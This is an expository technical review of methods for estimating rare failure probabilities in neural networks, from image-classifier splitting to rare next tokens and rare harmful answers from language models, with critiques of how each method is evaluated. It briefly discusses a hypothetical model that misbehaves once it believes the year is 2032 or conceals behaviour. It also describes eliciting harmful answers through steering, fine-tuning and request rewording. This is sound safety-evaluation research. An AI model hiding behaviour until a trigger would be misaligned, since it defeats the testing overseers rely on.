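Webb and colleagues' method gives no upper confidence bound. The 2021 paper provides one by discarding one sample at a time. Each step replaces the lowest-scoring of the N samples with a moved copy of another. This removes about 1/N of the remaining probability, so the estimate after k steps is (1 − 1/N)ᵏ. If every new copy is an independent draw, the number of steps before all the samples have failed follows a Poisson distribution with mean −N ln p, where p is the true failure probability.

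An evaluator can use this distribution to test whether p is below a critical value. With two samples, a critical value of 10⁻¹⁰ and α = 1%, she runs up to 64 steps. If at least one sample still hasn't failed by then, she certifies the image. At 40 moves per step, this takes about 2,600 runs of the classifier. Direct sampling would need 46 billion trials without a failure to support the same claim.

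Using only two samples saves computation, but the number of steps then varies so much that an image has a 95% chance of passing only if its p is below about 10⁻¹⁷. The running estimate is also useless with two samples, since its relative error at p = 10⁻¹⁰ is over 30,000%. More samples reduce both problems but require more computation.

Tit and colleagues compared the test with a formal verifier on 225 questions about networks that steer drones away from collisions. The test passed all 107 cases that the verifier proved safe, and gave an answer in six cases where the verifier gave none. It also passed nine cases that the verifier had found unsafe, although the critical value was 10⁻⁵⁰. Tit and colleagues explain this by saying that failures in these nine cases are even rarer than that. They may be right, and ten repeated runs gave the same decisions. But samples that never got near the failures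 would have produced the same result, and the 1% error rate doesn't rule this out, because it holds only if the copies are independent draws.

### How splitting goes wrong

If the chain moves too little, the new samples stay close to their parents and their scores barely rise. The algorithm then needs more levels than it should, and each extra level divides the estimate by ten. For example, if it takes twelve levels instead of nine, the estimate is 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁹.

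Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, found this problem in Webb and colleagues' method. For an MNIST image with p of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, the method's estimates were far too low with few moves per level and rose steadily with more. It needed at least 500 moves per level to reach the right value on average.

Their own method needed about ten. It uses the gradient of the score, which shows how to change each pixel to bring the image closer to failing. Gradients don't work well with a hard cut-off, so the method gives each sample a probability of survival that falls smoothly with its distance from failure, and makes the fall steeper at each stage. Computing the gradient requires access to the network's internals, whereas the original method needs only the network's outputs.

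On ResNet18, a larger network for photographs, Webb and colleagues' method returned zero in every setting that the 2023 paper tried. The reference value was 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, or about eleven failures per billion direct trials. The comparison is a little harsh, because these runs used at most 512 samples per level and the reference value comes from the gradient method itself. Still, it shows that a zero can be weak evidence that failures are absent or extremely rare. The algorithm stops and reports zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen cut-off, since it would otherwise run forever on an image that can't fail, but it also reports zero when the chain is stuck.

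When direct sampling finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on p. When splitting returns zero, the rule applies without assumptions about the chain only to the first N samples, which are independent draws. With N = 1,000, it shows only that p is below 0.3%. An evaluator who gets a zero from splitting should at least repeat the run with many more moves and try a deliberate attack on the same image.

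A misleading score causes similar trouble. Suppose that noise often makes a 4 look more like a 9, but never enough to change the label, while a rare pattern of noise turns it into a 7. The 9-like images fill the top 10% at every level and displace the ones that could have become a 7. The levels then slowly approach a maximum below zero while the estimate keeps shrinking. This wouldn't matter with perfect moves, because the number of levels would depend only on p, but a chain of small steps can't get back to the images that could become a 7. *Subset sampling method*, from the documentation of the reliability analysis library OpenTURNS, warns that the method fails for some shapes of failure region, and that knowledge of the system helps to avoid dramatic errors.

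Like importance sampling, splitting can miss one of several failure regions. Suppose one region has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and is easy to approach, and another has a probability of 10⁻⁶. Only one noisy image in 10,000 lies on the path to the second region, and 1% of the images on that path fail. The chain can't cross from one path to the other. In 90% of runs with 1,000 samples, no sample starts on the second path, and the estimate is about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times too low, with an apparent error of 28%. In most of the other runs, one sample starts there and the estimate is about 10⁻⁵, ten times too high. The estimates are right on average, but there is a 37% chance that ten independent runs all miss the second region and give similar estimates.

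### Learned scores and real noise

Many systems lack the natural score that classifiers have. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns a score from examples. A network converts each input into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close that list is to the lists for known failures. The paper also applies the method to a language model's internal activations.

On MNIST, Wang and colleagues' estimates were within about 1% of the true value on average, while a standard version of splitting was 2.4 times too high. However, the average p was 0.4%, so failures were common enough for direct sampling to supply the true value, and the test doesn't show that the learned score works for rare failures. Webb and colleagues' estimates agreed with direct sampling for common events, so the standard version's error probably comes from its settings, which Wang and colleagues took from an earlier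 study.

*SCARCE* also uses Ville's inequality to guarantee a 95% chance that the estimate is below 20 times the true value, provided that the estimate at each level isn't too high on average. This guarantee doesn't rule out estimates that are far too low, which are the more serious error for safety and account for most of splitting's failures.

All these methods assume the noise distribution is known. Real cameras don't add independent uniform noise to every pixel. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when the distribution is unknown. Comparing methods has also been difficult. The survey *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) found no benchmark for this kind of robustness, although *PRBench* (2025) has since introduced one.

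Splitting is usually unnecessary for estimating a failure rate across a whole set of images. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) extended Webb and colleagues' measure from one image to a whole network. Tit and colleagues (2023) point out that direct sampling is enough for this broader measure because a few fragile images account for most of the average. If one image in 1,000 changes its label in 10% of trials and the rest do so once in a billion, the overall rate is one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the fragile image.

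## Rare next tokens of small language models

A splitting algorithm can bring a noisy image closer to failure by changing every pixel slightly, but it can't change text this gradually because there is nothing halfway between two words. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses a small test problem to find out which methods still work. Wu and Hilton fed random strings of tokens to a language model and asked how often it would rank one particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. For the tokens they tested, the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

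### The test problem

Ranking "tree" first is harmless, but it stands in for a catastrophe because a program can check for it instantly and without error. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did the work, describes the general task as estimating the chance that a model's output meets any condition a computer can test. The condition could be "this action would cause large-scale harm" if someone had a reliable detector for that.

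Probabilities this small matter because they can rise sharply when conditions change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To catch it by ordinary testing, a tester must write documents that convince the model of the date, and a capable model may notice inconsistencies in them. With a good estimator, the tester would need only a distribution of documents broad enough to include a few convincing ones, for instance by filling in the president's name at random. The bad behaviour would be extremely rare under that distribution but could become routine once 2032 arrives. An audience member asked why the probability of a catastrophe under an ordinary distribution should be representative of its probability under a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that any adversarial training (training on inputs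 designed to make a model fail) has the same difficulty, since someone must first think of plausible situations.

The three models had one, two and four layers, and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Each always output its top-ranked token, so only the input was random. Angell and colleagues instead fix the question and let the answer vary. Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, each drawing the token at every position independently. One produced hexadecimal digits, another unrelated English words, and another "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation.

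They found the true values by brute force, running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution and counting how often each token ranked first. They then picked 256 tokens at random from those with a frequency between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. These values are still estimates. A one-in-a-billion token ranks first about four times in 2³² inputs, which gives a relative error of 48%. The lowest values are probably also a little too high, because a token had to rank first at least five times to be eligible.

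Each method could use only about as much computation as 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. With that many runs, direct sampling has a 48% chance of producing at least one hit if p is 10⁻⁵, but only a 0.7% chance if p is 10⁻⁷.

### Importance sampling over inputs

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a proposal distribution that makes the target token more likely, then reweight the inputs that produce it. The two methods differ in how they build the proposal distribution.

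Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (the gradient sampler, for short) changes the odds at each position separately. A language model gives every token a logit, and the gradient of the target's logit shows roughly how much that logit would change if a different token stood at a given position. Averaging these gradients over many inputs gives a score sᵢ(v) for each token v at each position i. If fᵢ(v) is the token's original probability, the proposal is

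gᵢ(v) ∝ fᵢ(v) × e^(sᵢ(v)/T).

With T = 1, a token that raises the target's logit by 2 becomes about 7.4 times as likely, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. With T = 0.5, it becomes about 55 times as likely. A lower T therefore produces more hits but more uneven weights. The scores are averages over inputs drawn from the proposal, which depends on the scores, so they need repeated updating.

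This proposal works well if each token contributes separately to the target's logit, but badly if the model responds to combinations of tokens. Suppose the target has the highest logit only when the last two input tokens are the same. No single token makes that more likely on average, so the gradient sampler has little information to use.

Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling (the chain sampler) scores the whole input instead. Its proposal is

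g(x) ∝ f(x) × e^(M(x)/T),

where M(x) is the target's logit on input x. Nobody can draw from this directly, so the method uses a Markov chain. At each step it picks a random position, uses the gradient to choose a promising replacement token, and then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that keeps the chain's long-run distribution equal to g. Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for writing jailbreaks. Each hit has weight Z × e^(−M(x)/T), where Z is the average of e^(M(x)/T) under the original distribution and also has to be estimated. The chain must also reach all the important kinds of hit within the budget.

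If either sampler never finds an input that puts the target first, its estimate is zero.

### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods can give a positive estimate even if the target never comes first in the sample. The model condenses the whole input into 512 numbers, its final activations, and then computes the logits from them. These numbers alone determine which token comes first. Activation extrapolation, ARC's idea, records the activations or logits for random inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often the target would come first under that distribution.

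Gaussian Logit Difference is the simplest version. For each input it records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit, and treats this gap as normally distributed. If the average gap is 20 and the standard deviation is 4, the gap has to fall five standard deviations below its average to reach zero, which happens with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If the standard deviation is really 4.4, or 10% higher, the probability is more than nine times as high. A tail slightly heavier than normal can also cause a large error.

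Wu and Hilton first tried to model the logits as normal and found that the fit missed the tails. What helped was dividing the activations into two parts, and this became Quadratic Logit Decomposition (logit decomposition, for short):

1. Record the activations for n random inputs and rescale them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This is called whitening.
2. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the target come first, and note its direction.
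3. Split each recorded vector into its component along that direction and the remainder.
4. Combine every component with every remainder, and report the share of the n² combinations in which the target comes first.

With 65,536 inputs, there are 4.3 billion combinations of component and remainder, as many as the direct trials used to estimate the true values. To avoid checking them one by one, the method works out which components would put the target first for each remainder, then uses a sorted list to count how many recorded components qualify.

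The method assumes that components and remainders are independent, but whitening only removes correlation. Suppose each is unusually large in magnitude for one input in 1,000, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. If they were independent, the chance that both are large would be one in a million. If the same inputs make both large, the chance is one in 1,000, yet they can still be uncorrelated because their signs vary. The method also requires both parts to contribute about equally to the target's logit. If the component alone had to be more extreme than any in the sample, recombining the sample wouldn't help.

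### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

Ordinary squared error is useless for comparing these methods. Estimating zero for a one-in-a-billion token gives a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, while being 10% off for a one-in-100,000 token gives 10⁻¹², a million times more. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura-Saito loss instead. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

A tenfold underestimate has p/p̂ = 10 and costs 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7. A tenfold overestimate has p/p̂ = 0.1 and costs 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. The gap widens with the size of the error, so a hundredfold underestimate costs 94 and a hundredfold overestimate 3.6. (A footnote in ARC's post has the ratio upside down, which would swap these costs.)

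The loss is a proper scoring rule, so an evaluator who is unsure of p does best on average by reporting the mean of her beliefs about it. If she thinks p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵, she should report about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

An estimate of zero gives an infinite loss, and the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b before scoring it. They fitted a, b and c separately for each method, model and distribution, minimising the loss on every token except the one being scored.

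After this correction, both importance samplers beat logit decomposition, which beat the Gaussian fit. The gradient sampler did better on the smaller models and the chain sampler on the larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens. The Gaussian fit was barely better than the best constant guess. Direct sampling would also score about the same as a constant guess, because the correction changes all its zero estimates to the same number. Results varied a good deal between the eight distributions, and Hilton thinks some may be harder than others.

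This disappointed ARC, which had hoped to show the value of looking inside the model. A reply in the online thread *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* calls it a negative result for the group's agenda, though not a conclusive one. ARC still prefers activation methods because in some cases no search can succeed. For example, nobody can find an input whose SHA-256 hash (a scrambled 256-bit summary) begins with 100 zeros, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Hilton and others have since turned to networks with random weights, where methods of this kind can outperform sampling. He acknowledges that they haven't shown this for realistic trained transformers.

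### The objection to the correction

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison on the same models and distributions. They object that fitting a, b and c requires the true probabilities of similar tokens. An evaluator measuring a real failure doesn't have these, and wouldn't need the method if she could get them. The correction also hides an estimator's worst fault, returning zero, because the constant b replaces every zero with a sensible value.

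Leaving out the token being scored doesn't solve this problem, because the fit still uses the true values of the other tokens. An evaluator could fit the constants on more common tokens, whose probabilities direct sampling can measure, but this would give a poor estimate of b because most of the zeros occur for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no correction. For one token it is

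p^(β−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−β) dt,

with the integral running from p to p̂. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ is zero. The factor in front makes the same relative error cost about the same whether p is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The exponent β (α in their paper) sets how much worse underestimates are. With ε = 0, β = 2 gives exactly the Itakura-Saito loss, while β = 1.5 makes a tenfold error cost 3.0 in either direction. For an audit of catastrophic risks they suggest a β between 3 and 6. At β = 3, a tenfold underestimate costs 100 times as much as a tenfold overestimate.

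They also fixed a bug in the public code for logit decomposition and report that the method's results improved. The bug, as well as the correction, may therefore have contributed to the original ranking.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu's own estimator applies multilevel splitting to activations, which, unlike text, can change in small steps. It first records and whitens the activations for 65,536 random inputs, then approximates their distribution with an independent Student-t distribution for each coordinate, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. It then runs splitting as it would for images, with 2,000 activations in place of noisy pictures. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit. The estimator keeps the highest-scoring 40% at each level and moves each copy up to 900 times.

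Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion token takes about 23 levels. The moves follow the gradient of the fitted distribution, which pulls the activations back towards typical values, while the rising levels move the search towards the target. The method estimates the probability under the fitted distribution, so the estimate can be wrong if the fit is wrong. Some of the extreme activations may not correspond to any possible input.

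Parulekar and Liu report that splitting takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as logit decomposition. By their operation counts, it also takes roughly 40 times as much computation as the chain sampler, so the methods weren't compared using equal computation. By the same counts, splitting for all 256 tokens takes about half as much arithmetic as the 2³² direct trials, which measure every token in the vocabulary at once. Splitting saves a great deal of computation over direct trials only when the evaluator cares about a few events.

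### How the ranking reverses

The table shows the average loss on the one-, two- and four-layer models, in that order. Lower is better.

| Method | Equal penalties (β = 1.5) | Heavier penalty for underestimates (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient sampler | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Chain sampler | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| Logit decomposition | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
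| Activation splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

With equal penalties, activation splitting performs best on the one- and four-layer models and about as well as logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With β = 2, logit decomposition performs best on every model and distribution. Both importance samplers, which performed best in 2024, now do far worse than logit decomposition. Of the two, the gradient sampler still does better on the smallest model and the chain sampler on the largest, which supports that part of the original result.

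The reversal happens because the methods err in different directions. Logit decomposition estimates too high, especially for the rarest tokens. On most distributions its loss at β = 2 is around 5, the same as for a 400-fold overestimate. Activation splitting is closer to the truth on average, but some of its estimates are thousands of times too low. The importance samplers often return zero. At β = 2 and the paper's setting of ε, the loss for a zero estimate is about 3,000 for a one-in-a-billion token and 30 million for a one-in-100,000 token, so a few zeros can determine the average loss.

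Parulekar and Liu reasonably conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on how serious each kind of error is. But an evaluator who is unsure of p should also report different estimates under the two penalties. If she thinks p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵, her best report is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 2 but 10⁻⁷ at β = 1.5, because the factor p^(β−2) gives more weight to the smaller value. Their argument that this factor creates no incentive to distort an estimate therefore holds only for an evaluator who knows p. Someone who plans to multiply the estimate by the number of users to predict how many failures to expect needs the mean, so β = 2 seems the better choice for that purpose.

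None of the averages is impressive. With equal penalties, always guessing 10⁻⁷ without using the model would give a loss of at most 16.2 on any token, which is less than every average in that column. At β = 2, always guessing 10⁻⁵ would give a loss of at most 8.2 on any token and about 4 on average. Both guesses depend on knowing the range of the test tokens' probabilities. The rule of three doesn't require that knowledge, and its bound after 65,536 trials without a hit, 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, would still give a loss of less than 10 on any token.

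There is a good case for Wu and Hilton's correction. It gives every method the best constant, so a method can beat that constant only if its estimates contain information about individual tokens. Both importance samplers and logit decomposition beat it. Their estimates are therefore informative, but the uncorrected scores show that an evaluator can't yet rely on them as they are.

Repeating activation splitting doesn't reveal its errors. Parulekar and Liu ran it five times on each of 264 targets, and the five estimates usually agreed to within about 25%. The errors varied far more from token to token, with a standard deviation of between 0.7 and 3.1 orders of magnitude. Most of the worst underestimates were for hexadecimal strings, and the fitted distribution seems to be the cause. On twelve such tokens, the standard fit produced one estimate that was at least 1,000 times too low, while a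 normal distribution produced eleven.

Activation splitting's advantage is also mostly limited to the rarest tokens, where the true values are least certain. For tokens with more than 2,000 hits in the brute-force run, logit decomposition did better on the two- and four-layer models even with equal penalties.

### From one token to harmful behaviour

ARC points out that if a single token were dangerous, a developer could simply block it. Harmful answers usually run to many tokens, and the model computes new activations after each one. All three activation methods require the event to depend on a single set of activations, so they would need substantial changes to handle a whole answer. A grader can still define the event, and ARC suggests asking GPT-4 whether a program contains bugs. But the tested model has no logit for the grader's verdict that could guide the importance samplers.

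The inputs are unrealistic too, because real questions aren't strings of independent tokens. The gradient sampler needs that independence, and the chain sampler would be harder to run without it. Logit decomposition and the Gaussian fit could be applied unchanged to any distribution the evaluator can sample from, though nothing here shows they would be accurate.

Wu and Hilton also chose their target tokens at random, whereas developers train models specifically to avoid harmful answers. This training may change how activations behave near such an answer, so an extrapolation that works for a random token such as "tree" could fail for a behaviour that training has suppressed or that a model conceals.

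The results also don't show which method would be most accurate on a large model. The better importance sampler changed between the one-layer and four-layer models, and current models have dozens of layers. Few evaluators could run such a model 4.3 billion times to find the true values, so most would have to test the methods on failures common enough to count and assume that the methods remain accurate for rarer ones.

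## Rare harmful answers estimated with an altered model

Llama-3.1-8B's most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of StrongREJECT's 313 requests, but when Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 random answers to each request, they got at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of them. Estimating Q(c), the risk of a harmful answer to one fixed request, is harder when that risk is very small. Parulekar and Liu note that this differs from their problem, estimating the probability of one unlikely next token, partly because harmfulness depends on the complete answer.

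The share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Microsoft's Phi-4, and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model tested. Llama-3.1-8B at first had fewer such requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but more after about 1,000 answers per request. Which model looks safer can therefore depend on how many answers an evaluator draws.

Drawing 10,000 answers to each of the 313 requests takes 3.13 million answers per model. If the probability of a harmful answer were 10⁻⁴ for every request, measuring each probability to within 10% would take about 313 million answers in total. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed by using importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered copy of the model.

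### The weight of a whole answer

Let f be the original model's distribution over answers and g the proposal's. An answer x has the weight

w(x) = f(x)/g(x) = ∏ f(xₜ | earlier tokens) / g(xₜ | earlier tokens),

with one ratio for each token. An engineer who simulates traffic has to guess f from recorded driving. Here f is the system under test, and the model itself supplies every probability in the product.

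The weights can vary widely because each is a product of many per-token ratios. If f gives every token of a 200-token answer 1.1 times the probability that g gives it, the weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁸. If the ratio is 0.9 throughout, the weight is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. One answer of the first kind counts as much as more than 10¹⁷ of the second, so the estimate can depend entirely on whether the sample includes an answer of the first kind.

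Only the harmful answers' weights enter the estimate. They needn't be close to 1, but they should be close to one another. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, derive a formula that separates this requirement from the need for frequent hits. Let r be the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful, and let D be the variance of those answers' weights divided by the square of their mean. The relative error of an estimate from n answers is then

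√((1 − r + D)/(rn)).

Direct sampling has r = p and D = 0, so its relative error is the usual √((1 − p)/(np)). If half the proposal's answers are hits (r = 1/2) and all the hits have the same weight (D = 0), 100 answers give a relative error of 10%, however small p is. If r is still 1/2 but D is 9, the same relative error requires 1,900 answers, because the effective sample size is only a tenth of the number of hits.

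### A shifted model as the proposal

Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution by activation steering, which shifts the numbers inside the network while it writes so that unsafe answers become more likely. The strength of the shift is adjustable, and each strength gives a different distribution. A stronger shift produces more unsafe answers but makes the answers less like those the original model would write. Two more settings bring the proposal closer to the original model's distribution.

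One option is to mix the two models at each token, taking a share α of the probabilities from the original model and 1 − α from the shifted one. The ratio of the original model's probability to the mixture's then can't exceed 1/α for any token. This is a weaker cap than a defensive mixture provides in car simulation, because the weight of a whole answer is the product of its token ratios and is capped only at (1/α)ᵀ for T tokens. With α = 50% and 200 tokens, the cap is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Even with α = 90% it is more than a billion, and lowering it to 10 would take an α of about 98.9%. A useful cap requires choosing between the two models once per answer, so that a share ε of complete answers comes from the original and no weight exceeds 1/ε. Mixing token by token guarantees little, but it can still reduce the variance by bringing the ratios closer to 1.

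The other setting switches models partway through the answer, so that the shifted model writes the first few tokens and the original writes the rest, where every ratio is 1. If the switch comes after 20 tokens, a ratio of 1.1 per token gives a weight of only 6.7. Switching suits failures that depend on how an answer begins, but it helps little with failures that develop later.

Suppose the original model starts to comply with a request in one of every 10,000 answers, and half of those answers turn out harmful. All its other answers start with a refusal, but one in 10,000 of these refusals later turns into a harmful answer. The total risk is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and two-thirds of it comes from the failed refusals. An altered model that starts to comply half the time and then switches back to the original will produce about 250 harmful answers of this kind in a run of 1,000, each with a weight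 of 0.0002. In 95% of runs it produces no failed refusals, and the estimate is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a third of the true risk, with an apparent relative error of less than 6%. In most of the remaining runs, a single failed refusal with a weight of 2 makes the estimate about 14 times too high.

Angell and colleagues choose the strength, the mixture and the switching point with the cross-entropy method. They draw answers under randomly chosen settings, then pick from a grid the setting that maximises

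Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ) log g(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The car simulations had to approach a crash through a series of milder events, but the shifted model produces harmful answers from the start. For each model, they tune on 10% of the requests and use the resulting setting for all 313. This saves computation, although a setting that works well on average may suit some requests badly. On all five models, the chosen setting gave a smaller squared error than the other strengths they tried.

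### Checking against 10,000 direct answers

For each request, Angell and colleagues compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted answers with one from 10,000 direct answers, and most pairs agreed well. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 direct answers would include a harmful answer only 5% of the time. They also detected a risk on more requests with 500 weighted answers than with 1,000 direct answers.

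The reference values are least reliable when harmful answers are rare, which is where the method would be most useful. The smallest nonzero value that 10,000 answers can give is 10⁻⁴, from a single harmful answer. A reference of 10⁻³ is based on only ten harmful answers, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this noise. They also excluded every request with a reference of zero. Judging by the repeated-sampling results, this removes about 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B.

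Leaving out the zeros also biases the remaining references upward. If a request has a true risk of 10⁻⁵, its reference is zero about 90% of the time, and otherwise it is at least ten times too high. A perfect method would therefore appear to underestimate these risks. The comparison is good evidence that the method works for probabilities above about 10⁻³, weaker evidence at 10⁻⁴, and almost no evidence below that.

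The 10- to 20-fold reduction in answers is therefore only for matching a rough reference estimate. The reduction could be larger for an evaluator who wants a relative error of 10% at a probability of 10⁻⁴, since direct sampling would need a million answers, but these experiments can't show that. The figure also excludes the answers used for tuning and the computation needed to find each answer's probability under both models.

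The method also worked on harmless but leading questions, 20 testing for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for hallucination (inventing facts). An answer counted as a hit only if it showed the trait and was coherent, which excluded any nonsense the shifted model wrote. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

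### Rewording the request

Because the estimate took less computation, Angell and colleagues could test how much the wording of a request affects its risk. They asked xAI's Grok-3 for 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests and estimated the risk of each rewording. Rewording changed many of the estimated risks by several orders of magnitude. In one example, Phi-4's estimated risk was 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the worst of the 25 rewordings.

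They checked the high estimates by sampling 100 answers per request from the unmodified models. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a subset of 100 original requests, compared with 61% of the worst rewordings. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with the references, because the method picked out dangerous wordings and direct sampling then confirmed them. The gap between original requests and rewordings also means that the risk for one wording is a poor guide to the risk for a topic.

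The low estimates remain unconfirmed, because collecting a hundred harmful answers at a rate of 5 × 10⁻¹² would take about 2 × 10¹³ answers. For 1,000 weighted answers to give an estimate that small, each harmful answer among them must have a weight of at most 5 × 10⁻⁹, which means that the original model would almost never write it. The risk may be that low, or the proposal may have missed the harmful answers that the original model is more likely to write. Some of the apparent effect of rewording could therefore be error in the estimates for the original wordings.

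Longer answers make the weights harder to control. Angell and colleagues suggest extending the method to conversations with a simulated user and to reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. The weight then includes a ratio for every token the proposal generates. Suppose each ratio has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.001 under the proposal, regardless of the preceding tokens. The average squared weight is 1.2 for 200 tokens but about 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. Switching back to the original model early would avoid most of this growth, if the opening generated by the proposal is enough to produce the failure.

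### Training the proposal

Yang and colleagues create the proposal by training the model with Iterative Unalignment, which makes small changes to its parameters (usually called weights, but unrelated to importance weights). The proposal is still a language model, so its probabilities are easy to compute. Changing the parameters can also alter the model's behaviour in more ways than a fixed shift can.

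Early training batches contain no hits, so the event itself provides almost no training signal. Yang and colleagues instead use a substitute score, S, that rises smoothly as the event becomes more likely. In their main test, a hit is a text that continues "Once upon a time" and contains a chosen token, such as "Sorceress". For each text, S is the log-probability that the proposal gives to the target token, averaged over positions. S can rise even if the token never appears. It only guides the search, and a text still counts as a hit only if it contains the token.

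If training raised S alone, the proposal could end up producing the event in only a few of the possible ways. Training therefore includes a penalty, R, for moving away from the original model. R is the sum over positions of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. The error of the final estimate depends on D, but texts that the proposal rarely writes can dominate D, so an estimate of D from a batch will often be too low. R depends mainly on texts that the proposal does write, so a batch estimates it much more accurately.

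The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 128 texts from the current proposal, which starts as the original model.
2. Change the parameters slightly to raise the average of S − λR, where λ is the strength of the penalty.
3. Compute the effective sample size as a share of the batch, and raise λ if this is below a target or lower it if it is above. Once at least 10% of the texts are hits, use only the hits and set the target at 10% of their number.
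4. After 300 rounds, stop training and estimate p from fresh texts.

A fixed λ worked badly at both extremes. A weak penalty let the proposal collapse onto a few kinds of text, which made the estimates far too low, and a strong penalty left many batches with no hits. If the feedback reaches its target and 30% of the texts are hits, the formula gives a relative error of 10% with about 3,200 texts, even for a one-in-a-billion event. As in the car simulations, the effective sample size doesn't show whether the proposal misses some hits, so Yang and colleagues use it only to adjust λ.

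### Testing on events as rare as one in a billion

The tests covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. For 246 events, one chosen token had to appear within 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Another ten required three tokens, in a set order or in any order, and 63 required a simple profanity classifier's score to exceed a cut-off. The rarest event had a probability of about 10⁻⁹.

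Measuring such a probability to within 10% by counting hits would take about 10¹¹ texts. For the single-token events, Yang and colleagues instead drew 1,024,000 ordinary texts and recorded the probability of the target token at every position up to its first appearance. The sum of these probabilities over a text has an expected value of exactly p, and every text contributes to the estimate even if the token never appears. For Gemma-2's rarest event, the relative error was 1.3%. These reference values are far more reliable than those available for harmful answers.

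The measure of accuracy was the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(p̂/p)|, where p̂ is an estimate of the true probability p. A value of 1 means that 95% of repeated estimates are within a factor of ten of p, and an estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. Squared relative error would have been misleading because it is at most 1 for an underestimate, even an estimate of zero, but 9,801 for a hundredfold overestimate. For one token with a probability near 10⁻¹⁰, the trained proposal's estimates were scattered and mostly too low, yet their squared relative error showed the largest improvement over direct sampling.

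Direct sampling reaches factor-of-ten accuracy once it has a 95% chance of producing at least one hit. That takes about 3/p texts, as in the rule of three. The table compares this with the number the trained proposals needed on GPT-2 Small. Each single-token row is an average over ten events.

| Event | Probability | Direct texts | Proposal texts | Saving in texts | Saving including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
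| One token within 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 250,000 times | 1,750 times |
| One token within 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 84,000 times | 949 times |
| Three tokens in order, within 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090 times | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order, within 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 196 times | 11 times |

Even including training, the method cut computing time for single tokens in this range by an average factor of more than 800 at every text length and accuracy level that Yang and colleagues plotted. For 50-token texts, training and estimation together took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 24 days. With only 128 texts after training, 95% of estimates for GPT-2 events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were typically accurate to within a factor of about 15.

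Training a proposal is worthwhile only for rare events. On ten-token texts, training took as long as drawing about 46,000 direct samples, so direct sampling is faster for a token with a probability above roughly 1 in 15,000. Each event also needs its own proposal, whereas Angell and colleagues tune once per model. Training one proposal for Gemma-2 took 45 minutes, so training 313 would take nearly ten days on one processor, even for ten-token texts.

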